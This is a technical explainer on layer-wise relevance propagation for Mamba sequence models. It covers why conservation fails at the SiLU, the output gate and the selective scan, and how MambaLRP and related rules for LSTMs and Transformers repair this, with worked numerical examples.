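# Relevance propagation through Mamba's selective scan: where conservation fails and how it is repaired

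## Mamba, relevance propagation and the conservation requirement

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as an image classifier's score for the class "wild boar". It divides that score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's portion among the units of the layer before, and continues until every pixel or word of the input has a share of the score, called its relevance. Relevance can be negative, which means that the pixel or word counted against the class.

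In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) defined relevance propagation by a constraint called conservation, which requires the relevances in every layer, from the output down to the input, to have the same sum. If the output score is 6, the pixel relevances must total 6.

The simplest version of LRP does not satisfy conservation in Mamba. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed this sequence model as a less computationally demanding alternative to the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, applied the simplest version of LRP to two trained models: a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters, which classified sentences from film reviews, and Vim-S, an image classifier with Mamba layers. For each example,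 they compared the output score with the sum of the relevances at the input, and the two differed greatly. The backward pass should only divide the output score among the inputs, but the relevances it assigns can add up to more or less than that score. A few identifiable operations in the Mamba block cause this mismatch, and their method, also called MambaLRP, changes the backward pass at each of them.

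### One Mamba block in order

A Mamba model is a stack of blocks with the same design. Each position in the sequence, a word fragment or an image patch, enters a block as a vector. Two learned linear projections turn this vector into two wider ones, each twice the original width in Gu and Dao's models. The block processes the first in its main branch and uses the second in a gate near the end.

On the main branch, a short convolution mixes each channel's values (a channel is one coordinate of the vector) across a few neighbouring positions. The SiLU activation function then multiplies each result by its own logistic sigmoid: SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). SiLU(x) is almost x for large positive x and almost zero for large negative x, with a smooth curve in between. The output at position t, u_t, is the input to the scan.

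From u_t the block computes three more quantities, the selection parameters. The input projection B_t and the readout C_t are linear functions of u_t. The step size τ_t, which Gu and Dao write as Δ, is a linear function of u_t plus a learned constant, sent through the softplus function log(1 + e^x) to keep it positive. These parameters steer the selective scan, a recurrence that carries a hidden state h from each position to the next, starting from zero:

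h_t = Ā_t h_(t-1) + B̄_t u_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D u_t

Here Ā_t = exp(τ_t A), where A is a learned matrix that does not vary with the input, and B̄_t is approximately τ_t B_t. Ā_t sets how much of the old state survives, B̄_t writes the new input into the state, and C_t maps the state to the output. The term D u_t adds the input directly to the output, using a fixed learned weight D. Selection makes Ā_t and B̄_t depend on the current input, so an informative word can replace much of the state while a filler word leaves it almost unchanged.

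Mamba uses a diagonal A, so each channel has a small set of state values that fade independently. With A = −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of the old state value, while a step size of 3 keeps about 5 per cent. Gu and Dao prove that with one state value per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, the scan is exactly the gated recurrence used in older recurrent networks, h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t u_t, where g_t is a sigmoid of a linear function of the input.

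The definition of B̄_t is approximate because papers use two different formulas. Gu and Dao give B̄_t = (τ_t A)^(−1) (exp(τ_t A) − I) τ_t B_t, whereas *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) and *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, use τ_t B_t. With A = −1 and B_t = 1, the longer formula gives 0.095 and the shorter one 0.1 for a step size of 0.1, but for a step size of 3 they give 0.95 and 3. Gu and Dao start training with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, where the difference is small. A backward rule for attribution has to follow the operations of the actual forward pass, so it should use whichever formula the code computes. With the shorter formula, the written term τ_t B_t u_t is a product of three quantities that all depend on the input.

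Gu and Dao made the layer's parameters depend on the input because this improves performance on tasks such as Selective Copying, in which the model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random distances among irrelevant ones. A network with an older state-space layer, whose parameters stay the same at every position, reached 18.3 per cent accuracy on this task. The same network with the selective layer reached 97.0 per cent. The dependence on the input is therefore central to what Mamba can do, and an explanation method must account for it.

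Writing the recurrence out from the first position gives the output as one sum over earlier positions s:

y_t = Σ_(s≤t) C_t Ā_t Ā_(t-1) … Ā_(s+1) B̄_s u_s + D u_t

For s = t there are no factors Ā. If the factors in front of u_s were constants, this would be an ordinary weighted sum, which LRP could handle without difficulty. In Mamba, however, these factors also depend on the input. The vector u_s is both the content that the state stores and an input to the coefficients that determine how strongly the state stores and reads that content.

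The output gate follows the scan. The second projection from the start of the block passes through its own SiLU, and the block multiplies the result by y_t element by element. A linear output projection then returns the vector to its original width. The residual path adds the block's input, so the next block receives the old vector plus the change to it. Between blocks, a normalisation layer rescales the vectors to a standard size.

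Mamba-based image models apply the same scan to sequences of patches. Vision Mamba, the family that includes Vim-S, is one example. VMamba, which Kakati and Puhan study, unfolds its feature map into four sequences along different directions, scans each one and merges the outputs.

### Dividing relevance in a linear layer

The basic LRP rule concerns a layer of weighted sums. Unit i has the activation a_i and feeds unit k through the weight w_ik, so it contributes a_i w_ik to the sum at k. The rule sends the relevance of k back in the same proportions:

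R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

The relevance of unit i is then the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. Because the fractions for each k add up to 1, the layer passes on exactly the relevance it received.

If a unit has inputs of 2, 1 and 4 with weights of 3, −2 and 0.5, the inputs contribute 6, −2 and 2, and the output is 6. If this output is the score to be explained, its relevance is 6 and the inputs receive 6, −2 and 2. If the unit lies deeper in the network and has a relevance of 3, they receive 3, −1 and 1. The second input lowered the output, so its relevance has the opposite sign from the other two.

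Other rules also satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues note that a decomposition with the right sum is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful, and they give the counterexample of dividing the output according to the absolute size of each contribution. The two rules compare as follows on the three inputs above.

| Input | Weight | Contribution | Proportional rule | Absolute-value rule |
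|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Sum | | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both columns conserve relevance, but the absolute-value rule assigns positive relevance to the second input, which reduced the output. It also treats the second and third inputs alike, although the third increased the output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) therefore calls for further criteria, including how a pixel's relevance relates to its effect on the function.

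Conservation leaves much undecided, but there are still reasons to require it. For Bach and colleagues, relevance is meant to be a contribution to the prediction, so the relevances should add up to the prediction. If each layer preserves the sum, the pixel relevances add up to it as well. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) claims that conserving the sum locally also ensures a proper redistribution over the whole image and lets one add the relevances of a pixel's colour channels to get the total for that pixel. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues stress the harm done when conservation fails and the backward pass itself amplifies or suppresses a feature that the forward pass treated differently.

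That last argument is the strongest one for Mamba, because a violation rarely inflates all relevance scores by the same factor. In the function f = a + b² at a = 5 and b = 2, the two terms are 5 and 4, so a contributes more. A backward rule that doubles the relevance passing through the square assigns 5 to a and 8 to b. The total is then 13 instead of 9, and b ranks above a. Dividing both scores by 13/9 would restore the total but not the order. A residual path likewise adds an unchanged vector to the output of a more complicated branch, so an error in the branch shifts the balance between the two.

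As Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) note in *XAI for Transformers*, requiring conservation at every layer is stricter than requiring a correct total at the input. The stricter requirement is also useful for diagnosis, because errors in two layers can cancel in the total, but a check on each component finds both. However, Kakati and Puhan, whose own method satisfies a version of the requirement to numerical precision, call such completeness an accounting property that does not by itself make an attribution faithful, that is, true to what the model's output depends on. Only separate experiments can establish faithfulness.

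The proportional rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator approaches zero. For example, contributions of 6, −2 and −3.9 sum to 0.1, so the rule multiplies the unit's relevance by 60, −20 and −39. These factors add up to 1, so relevance is still conserved, but small changes in the activations can cause large changes in the individual relevances. Practical versions of LRP add a small stabilising term to the denominator or give extra weight to contributions of one sign.

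### LRP as a modified gradient

Gradient×Input is a simpler method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models* contrasts it with sensitivity analysis, which for a linear classifier returns the squared weights regardless of the pixel values. In the example above, sensitivity analysis would give 9, 4 and 0.25, placing the third input far behind the second although their contributions were equally large.

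For a linear layer without a bias, Gradient×Input and the basic LRP rule are the same thing. Ali and colleagues show this by writing relevance at both ends of a layer in gradient form, R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i and R(y_j) = y_j · ∂f/∂y_j, where f is the output of the whole network. The chain rule connects the two sets of derivatives, and substitution gives

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i / y_j) · R(y_j)

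In a linear layer, the derivative ∂y_j/∂x_i is the weight w_ij, and y_j is the sum of the contributions x_i w_ij over i. The fraction is then x_i w_ij divided by that sum, which is the proportional rule.

A bias breaks the equality between the summed scores and the output. Adding a bias of 2 to the three-input example raises the output to 8, but Gradient×Input still assigns 6, −2 and 2. The missing 2 belongs to the bias, which receives no relevance because it is not an input. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that in networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero, the Gradient×Input scores sum exactly to the output if there are no biases, and that any biases account for the rest. It also found that implicit biases, such as the running averages inside batch normalisation, are often much larger than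 the explicit ones.

The two methods can also differ in how they treat activation functions. The rule of Bach and colleagues divides a neuron's relevance according to the contributions to its weighted sum, whatever function the neuron applies afterwards, while the gradient multiplies by the slope of that function. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that LRP with a small stabiliser is the ordinary chain rule with each activation's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the unit is active and both 0 when it is inactive. This explains the result in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) that LRP reduces to Gradient×Input in networks with piecewise linear activations, provided that the calculation includes the bias terms. The slope and the ratio differ for a curved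 function such as the SiLU.

One can implement LRP by programming a separate backward rule for each type of layer, or by letting standard software compute a gradient and intervening where the gradient would violate conservation. The usual intervention is to freeze, or detach, some quantity, so that the backward pass treats it as a constant while the forward pass, and therefore the prediction, stays the same. For Transformers, Ali and colleagues froze the attention weights and the scale factor in normalisation, then ran ordinary Gradient×Input with no extra computation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the same approach to Mamba. They start from Gradient×Input, test each component for conservation and modify the gradient where the test fails.

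### Scaling and the sum of relevance

A short piece of calculus predicts the outcome of many of these tests. Suppose that multiplying all inputs of a function g by a positive number s multiplies its output by s^k:

g(s x) = s^k g(x)

Such a function is homogeneous, and k is its degree. Differentiating both sides with respect to s and then setting s to 1 gives Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions:

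Σ_i x_i · ∂g/∂x_i = k · g(x)

The left side is the sum of the Gradient×Input scores, so that sum equals k times the output. The same holds for a layer inside a network. If every output y_j of the layer has degree k in the layer's inputs, multiplying the equation for each y_j by ∂f/∂y_j and adding the results shows that the relevance below the layer is k times the relevance above it. Degree 1 conserves relevance, degree 2 doubles it, and degree 0 makes it sum to zero. This derivation is elementary and not a new finding about Mamba, but it unites under one criterion the results that Ali et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. prove component by component with the chain rule.

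The ReLU and linear layers without biases have degree 1. A product of two linear functions has degree 2, because doubling the input doubles both factors and quadruples the product. The function b² from the earlier example is the simplest case, and its Gradient×Input score of 8 is twice its output of 4. Degrees multiply when one function feeds another, so two degree-2 layers in series have degree 4 and return four times the relevance.

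A layer has degree 0 when it divides its input by the input's own size. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing it by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the score is the first of these numbers, 0.6, Gradient×Input assigns 0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second. These relevances sum to zero because scaling both inputs together leaves the score unchanged. If the length is held fixed at 5, the layer becomes linear, and the relevances are 0.6 and 0.

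Normalisation layers behave almost exactly like this. Ali and colleagues prove that in LayerNorm, the variant common in Transformers, Gradient×Input retains only the fraction 1 − Var/(ε + Var) of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If Var is 1 and ε is 0.00001, about one part in a hundred thousand remains. Without ε, the sum would be exactly zero. They call this a relevance collapse, and treating the denominator as a constant removes it.

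Many functions have no fixed degree k. For a function g of one variable, relevance is instead multiplied by the local factor x · g′(x)/g(x). For a linear function with a bias, this factor is the share of the output that does not come from the bias, which is 6/8 in the example above. For the exponential function e^x, the factor is x. At x = 0.5 the exponential halves the relevance, and at x = −2 it doubles the relevance and reverses its sign, so evidence for a class would appear as evidence against it. The change in relevance can be less regular for functions of several variables. Ali and colleagues find that in a Transformer's attention head, under a centring assumption, the surplus depends on the covariance between the tokens and the scores that weight them. This covariance varies between inputs and can have either sign.

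Because of how it is derived, the criterion tests only the sum of the relevance, so a layer can pass and still distribute its relevance badly. Two attributions with the same sum can rank the inputs differently, as happened with the absolute-value rule.

### The methods used for comparison

Studies of Mamba compare LRP with a few other attribution methods besides plain Gradient×Input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with different random noise, to smooth out the gradient's rapid local changes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 30 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15.

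Attention-style methods for Mamba treat the coefficients of the unrolled scan as if they were a Transformer's attention weights between positions, and build a non-negative heat map from them.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which needs a reference input, such as a black image or a word embedding of zeros. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies this average by the input minus the reference. The resulting attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the reference.

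Integrated Gradients therefore has its own conservation property without layer-specific rules, but it needs many gradient evaluations and depends on the reference. Euler's theorem links it to Gradient×Input. If a whole network is homogeneous of degree k and the reference is zero, the gradient at a fraction s of the way to the input is s^(k−1) times the gradient at the input. Averaging this factor over s from 0 to 1 gives 1/k, so Integrated Gradients equals Gradient×Input divided by k. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this relation, for degrees of 1 and above, to compute Integrated Gradients with a single forward and backward pass. Dividing by k would also fully repair Gradient×Input in such a network. A single division does not work for Mamba because its sigmoids, exponentials and residual sums have no common degree, so the correction has to differ between operations.

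## The SiLU activation and the output gate

Both the main branch and the gate branch of a Mamba block contain a SiLU. Because SiLU has no fixed degree of homogeneity, the amount of relevance that Gradient×Input gains or loses there depends on the SiLU's input.

### Relevance through the SiLU

The slope of y = x · σ(x) is σ(x) + x · σ′(x). Multiplying it by x and by ∂f/∂y, where f is the output to be explained, gives

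x · ∂f/∂x = (∂f/∂y) · y + (∂f/∂y) · σ′(x) · x²

The left side is the relevance at the input of the SiLU, and the first term on the right is the relevance at its output. The second term is the surplus, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call the residual. A sigmoid always has a positive slope, so the residual is zero only if x or ∂f/∂y is zero. Because σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), the right side is also the relevance of y multiplied by the factor

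1 + x(1 − σ(x))

The table gives this factor for several inputs, with ∂f/∂y = 1 so that the correct relevance is simply the output.

| Input x | SiLU output | Gradient×Input | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.03 | 0.13 | −3.97 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.76 |
| −1.28 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 4.97 | 5.13 | 1.03 |

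For positive inputs, the relevance is at most 28 per cent too large. The error can be larger for negative inputs. Part of the relevance is lost between 0 and −1.28, all of it is lost at −1.28, and its sign is reversed below −1.28. At x = −2, for example, a unit that lowered the output by 0.24 receives a relevance of +0.18.

The reversal happens because the SiLU is not monotonic. Its curve falls from almost zero at the far left to a minimum of −0.28 at x = −1.28, then rises. Gradient×Input applies the slope at x to the whole interval between 0 and x. At x = −2 the slope is −0.09, so the method predicts that moving from 0 to −2 changes the output by +0.18. The slope is accurate for small changes around −2, but it poorly approximates the change between 0 and −2.

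The factor of −3.97 at x = −5 applies to an output of only −0.03, so the residual is a better measure of the harm. It has the same size at x and −x, and peaks near x = ±2.4 at about 0.44 times ∂f/∂y. It always has the sign of ∂f/∂y, so the errors add up across units whose ∂f/∂y has the same sign. For example, two units with inputs of 2 and −2, both feeding the output with a weight of 1, contribute 1.52 together, but Gradient×Input assigns them 2.36, which is 55 per cent too much.

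Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repair this by holding the sigmoid constant in the backward pass. The slope of the SiLU is then σ(x), so Gradient×Input returns x · σ(x) · ∂f/∂y, which is the relevance of y. In their explicit form of the rule, the relevance passes through unchanged. The unit at x = 2 now receives 1.76 and the unit at x = −2 receives −0.24. If the rest of the network is linear in y, these are also the amounts by which the output would fall if each input were set to zero, because SiLU(0) = 0.

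LRP has long passed relevance unchanged through activation functions, but this is not always safe. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, a version of LRP for Transformers, describe how it can fail when a function has a non-zero output at an input of zero, as the plain sigmoid does (σ(0) = 0.5). The rule then gives relevance to a zero input, and the next layer's rule divides by that zero. In the softmax, which turns a Transformer's attention scores into weights, they saw relevances grow to about 10^15, while their own rule kept them between −4 and 4. The SiLU avoids this problem because a zero input gives a zero output, which carries no relevance.

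Each SiLU has one input x and one output y, so conservation requires all the relevance of y to go to x. The output gate multiplies two quantities, and conservation determines only their total relevance.

### How the gate doubles relevance

In each channel, the gate computes y = z_A · z_B, where z_A is the output of the scan and z_B is the gate branch after its SiLU. The derivative of y with respect to z_A is z_B, so Gradient×Input gives z_A a relevance of z_A · z_B · ∂f/∂y, which equals the relevance of y. z_B receives the same amount, so the two factors together receive twice the relevance of y. For example, if z_A = 3, z_B = 0.5 and ∂f/∂y = 1, then y has a relevance of 1.5 and the two factors receive 1.5 each, for a total of 3.

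Rezaei Jafari and colleagues follow the two amounts back to the block's input x. They assume that the repairs to the SiLU and the scan are already in place, so that both factors are locally linear in x. Each branch then returns to x exactly what it received, and the result is

x · ∂f/∂x = 2 · (∂f/∂y) · y

For a single input x = 2 with z_A = 1.5x and z_B = 0.25x, the output z_A z_B is 0.375x² = 1.5. Its derivative is 0.75x = 1.5, and multiplying by x gives 3, twice the output. Without the earlier repairs, the product still doubles the relevance, but each branch changes the amount again before it reaches x.

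Each of the two relevances is defensible on its own, because setting either z_A or z_B to zero removes the whole product. This test is called leave-one-out, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the reference for judging LRP. Leave-one-out also assigns the full value of a product to every factor. But the two relevances cannot both be shares of one total, because that would count the same 1.5 twice.

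The doubling compounds from block to block. Suppose that the normalisation scales are frozen, and that a share p of the relevance in a block's output comes from the gated branch and the rest from the residual path. The backward pass then returns 2p through the branch and 1 − p through the residual path, for a total of 1 + p. If p were 0.1 in every block (an invented value), relevance would grow by 10 per cent per block, and by a factor of 1.1^24, or about 9.8, over 24 blocks.

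The inflation is also uneven. Relevance that passes through three gated branches becomes eight times too large, while relevance that stays on the residual path is unchanged. In the illustration, relevance that never leaves the residual path should make up 0.9^24, or about 8 per cent, of the total, but the inflation reduces its share to 0.8 per cent. The inflation therefore overstates the relevance of inputs whose influence runs through many blocks, relative to inputs that reach the output more directly.

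The share p is negative when a block's contribution opposes the output, and the total relevance then shrinks. With p = −0.1, each block reduces the total to 90 per cent of its previous value. A trained network has blocks of both kinds, so the doubling can push the sum of relevances above or below the output score.

If the normalisation scales were not frozen in this calculation, relevance would collapse at the normalisation layer and the sum returning through the branch would be close to zero, whatever the gate had done above it. Repairing only the normalisation therefore exposes the gate's doubling. This applies to LRP-LN, one of the baselines in the tests by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, which freezes the normalisation scale but has no special rule for the gate.

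### Four rules for a product

Researchers had already encountered the problem in long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, an older type of recurrent network that keeps information in memory cells. An LSTM multiplies a signal, such as a value to be stored, by a gate, which is a sigmoid output between 0 and 1. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compared four ways of dividing the relevance R of this product between the signal and the gate.

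In the table below, z_g and z_s are the values of the gate and the signal before their activation functions. The example uses z_g = −2, z_s = 3 and R = 6.

| Rule | Share of the gate | Share of the signal | Gate, example | Signal, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0 | 6 |
| Half | R/2 | R/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Proportional | R · z_g/(z_g + z_s) | R · z_s/(z_g + z_s) | −12 | 18 |
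| Absolute-proportional | R · abs(z_g)/(abs(z_g) + abs(z_s)) | R · abs(z_s)/(abs(z_g) + abs(z_s)) | 2.4 | 3.6 |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule is taken from the rule for weighted sums, although the network never adds the gate to the signal, and it is likewise unstable when the two values nearly cancel. In the example, it splits a relevance of 6 into −12 and 18. Taking absolute values removes the instability, but the split still depends on comparing two numbers that play different roles in the computation.

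Signal-take-all comes from a 2017 paper on sentiment analysis by Arras, Montavon, Müller and Samek. Ding and colleagues used the proportional rule for machine translation the same year. RUDDER, a 2018 method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues for tracing delayed rewards to earlier actions, used both the proportional rule and the half rule.

The designers of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information. Arras and colleagues argue that a gate is therefore not itself information, just as a tap controls the flow of water but supplies none. Signal-take-all follows this reasoning and assigns all the relevance to the signal.

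They support the argument with deep Taylor decomposition. This framework treats the relevance of a unit as a function of the unit's inputs and approximates that function from a nearby point where it is zero. For the gated product they use the model

R = c · σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s)

where c is a constant and tanh is the signal's activation function. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so R is zero only where z_s = 0. The nearest such point leaves z_g at its actual value and moves only z_s. Since the gate has not moved, its term in the approximation is zero. The signal's term is c · σ(z_g) · z_s.

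If the network uses the identity or a ReLU instead of tanh, this term equals R exactly and the derivation yields signal-take-all. With tanh the two differ, because tanh flattens while its linear approximation keeps rising. At z_s = 2, tanh gives 0.96 and the approximation gives 2. For the standard LSTM, the derivation therefore determines which input receives the relevance, but the amount has to be set by requiring conservation.

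In 2019 Arras and colleagues listed signal-take-all as the only one of the four rules with a derivation of this kind. Achtibat and colleagues later found one for the half rule by expanding the product at the actual input instead of at a zero. Each factor's term then equals the full product y, so the terms sum to 2y and the expansion needs a constant of −y to correct the total. Dividing that constant equally between the two factors leaves each with y/2.

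They reach the same result with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over all the orders in which participants can join. Here, both factors start at zero and are restored one at a time. The product stays at zero until the last factor is restored, so that factor is credited with the whole product. Each factor comes last in half of the orders, so on average it receives half of the product.

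Taylor expansion can thus justify either rule, depending on the point around which one expands. The LSTM argument for choosing a zero of the signal does not transfer cleanly to Mamba, because it needs a gate that cannot be zero. Mamba's gate passes through a SiLU, which is zero at an input of zero, slightly negative for negative inputs and unbounded for positive ones. For a plain product of two numbers, the nearest zero is the point where the number smaller in magnitude vanishes. Expanding there would send all the relevance to the smaller factor, and the recipient would switch abruptly when the other factor became smaller.

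### What the LSTM experiments found

Arras and colleagues tested the four rules on an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five sentiment classes. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and removed up to five words from each. In correctly classified sentences, they removed the most relevant words first, and accuracy fell. In misclassified sentences, they removed the least relevant words first, which should include words that are evidence against the true class, and accuracy rose.

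On the first test, signal-take-all performed about as well as occlusion, which directly measures the effect of removing each word. The other three rules, including the half rule, were barely better than removing words at random on both tests.

Their second experiment used tasks with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add two marked numbers in a sequence of irrelevant ones, and averaged the results. The relevance of each marked number should follow its value.

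| Rule | Correlation with value, first number | Correlation with value, second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.95% |
| Half | 29.0% | 51.5% | 54.1% |
| Proportional | 0.8% | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| Absolute-proportional | 7.0% | 12.4% | 18.0% |

Gradient×Input also passed, with correlations above 99.9 per cent, although it does not conserve relevance at products. On a second task, subtraction, only Gradient×Input and signal-take-all gave the first number a correlation near 1 and the second a correlation near −1.

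The arithmetic results strongly favour signal-take-all, but only for very small networks. Its scores worsened when the LSTM had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suspect that larger networks also use their gates to store the values of the numbers. If so, those gates carry information, contrary to the argument behind the rule.

Another of their experiments shows the problem more plainly. In a small game, an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM without forget or output gates predicted the final reward from the sequence of moves. It learned to count coins through the signal and to open the input gate once the agent had the moneybag.

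Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, even though no coin would have counted without it. The half and proportional rules gave relevance to both, but lost a little inside the memory cell, mostly at the input gate of the first time step. In this task the prediction depended on the gate opening, and a rule that gives gates no relevance could not show this.

The half rule therefore failed on the standard LSTMs but succeeded on the modified one, where signal-take-all missed the decisive event. Which rule works better depends on how a network has learned to use its gates, which cannot be determined from the formula for the product.

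### The choice in MambaLRP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues considered three repairs for Mamba's output gate. Freezing the gate branch z_B sends all the relevance to the scan's output z_A, which is signal-take-all with the scan as the signal. Freezing z_A sends all the relevance to the gate branch. They adopted the third repair, which gives each factor half.

Without testing the idea, they rejected freezing the scan because the scan branch captures long-range dependencies. Freezing it would have severe consequences, since only the convolution and the scan move information between positions, and both lie on that branch. The gate branch, linear projections, normalisation and residual path process each position separately.

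If z_A were frozen in every block, relevance could not leave the position where the model's output is computed. In the study's Mamba language models, that is the last position, so the last token of a review would receive the entire score and every other token zero. The relevance would still sum to the output, apart from losses to biases, but the map would not show which tokens influenced the prediction.

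Freezing the gate branch avoids this and would be a reasonable choice. Against it, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that the half rule better preserves the direction of the gradient. Their implementation replaces the product with

y = 0.5 · z_A · z_B + 0.5 · [z_A · z_B]

where the square brackets mark a frozen quantity. The value of y does not change. Its derivatives with respect to z_A and z_B become 0.5 · z_B and 0.5 · z_A, each exactly half of the true derivative. The gradient at the gate becomes shorter but still points the same way, whereas freezing z_B sets one of its two components to zero. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that Gradient×Input with this modified product gives exactly the half rule.

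The half rule therefore does not change the ranking of inputs within a single gated branch. Gradient×Input would give the same order there, with every score twice as large. The rule corrects the balance between the branch and the residual path, and that balance makes a large difference across many blocks.

Preserving the gradient's direction is a weaker argument for the half rule than it may seem. The method modifies the gradient because the gradient is misleading at some operations, and it changes the gradient's direction at the SiLU and the scan by freezing quantities there. Better support comes from the perturbation tests of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, in which the half rule scored higher than freezing the gate branch on both film reviews and images.

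The half rule also has a drawback that follows from the layout of the block. Whatever the values of z_A and z_B, half of the branch's relevance goes through the gate and stays at the current position. Suppose the scan has carried the word "not" forward from the start of a sentence and the gate at the last word lets it through. The last word then receives half of that block's relevance because the gate opened there. That seems fair if the gate opened because of what the last word means, but if the gate is open at almost every position, half is too much and signal-take-all would describe the computation better.

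### Evidence from Transformers

Transformers contain the same kind of product. An attention layer multiplies value vectors, which carry content from each position, by attention weights, which set how much of each vector is used. Ali and colleagues froze the attention weights, which Arras and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper is in effect signal-take-all. Achtibat and colleagues instead apply the half rule and propagate the weights' half of the relevance back through the softmax.

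In perturbation tests on the language model LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on predicting the next word in Wikipedia text, while the method of Ali and colleagues scored 1.72 and 7.85. On an image Transformer, AttnLRP scored only slightly higher, 6.19 against 6.06, once both methods used the same rule in their linear layers. These results do not show the effect of the product rule alone, because the two methods also treat the softmax differently.

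Arras, Puri and colleagues compared the same two methods on a task where a model had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. A good explanation should mark the verb's subject as relevant, so they counted how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B the rate was 88 per cent with AttnLRP and 69 per cent with frozen attention weights. For GPT2-small, frozen weights did slightly better, at 74 per cent compared with 71 per cent for AttnLRP. They could not explain why the model families differed.

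You et al. favor freezing the weights, based on a different measure, correlation with leave-one-out scores. In the Transformer BERT, on two sets of film reviews, relevances from the method of Ali et al. correlated better with these scores than those from AttnLRP did. Freezing the weights helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's treatment could be better in the early ones. You et al. also prove that when a product has more than two factors, repeated halving gives them shares that depend on the order of multiplication. This ambiguity cannot arise at Mamba's output gate as long as the rule treats the gate as a product of two factors.

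## The selective scan and its input-dependent parameters

A token's contribution to a later output of the scan is a product of many factors, compared with two in the output gate. In a selective scan, all of these factors depend on the input. Gradient×Input assigns relevance for each dependence, so the total relevance assigned can be larger or smaller than the relevance of the scan's output, or have the opposite sign.

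### Fixed and selective scans

Gradient×Input conserves relevance in a scan with fixed parameters. With a decay of 0.5, B̄ = C = 1 and no skip term D u_t, the second output is y_2 = 0.5 u_1 + u_2. If u_1 = 2 and u_2 = 1, then y_2 = 2. Gradient×Input multiplies each input by its coefficient, which gives each token a relevance of 1, so the relevances sum to the output.

Relevance is also conserved when the coefficients differ between positions, such as a decay of 0.5 at one step and 0.9 at the next, because the output is still a weighted sum of the inputs. Conservation fails only when the coefficients depend on the input.

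To see this, keep the decay at 0.5 but let B̄_t = u_t and C_t = u_t, a one-channel version of Mamba's linear projections. For the same two inputs, the first state is h_1 = 2 · 2 = 4. The second is h_2 = 0.5 · 4 + 1 · 1 = 3, and the output is y_2 = 1 · 3 = 3. Written as a function of the inputs, it is

y_2 = u_2 (0.5 u_1² + u_2²)

The derivative with respect to u_1 is u_1 u_2 = 2, and multiplying by u_1 gives the first token a relevance of 4. The derivative with respect to u_2 is 0.5 u_1² + 3 u_2² = 5, so the second token's relevance is 5. If the backward pass instead treats B̄_1 = 2, B̄_2 = 1 and C_2 = 1 as constants, the output is the weighted sum 1 · u_1 + 1 · u_2, and the tokens receive relevances of 2 and 1.

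| Token | Gradient×Input | Frozen parameters |
|---|---|---|
| u_1 = 2 | 4 | 2 |
| u_2 = 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 3 |

The Gradient×Input relevance scores sum to three times the output. This factor follows from Euler's theorem, because each term of y_2 is a product of three quantities that are linear in the input, which makes y_2 homogeneous of degree 3. Freezing the parameters makes the scores sum to the output and also reverses the ranking of the two tokens.

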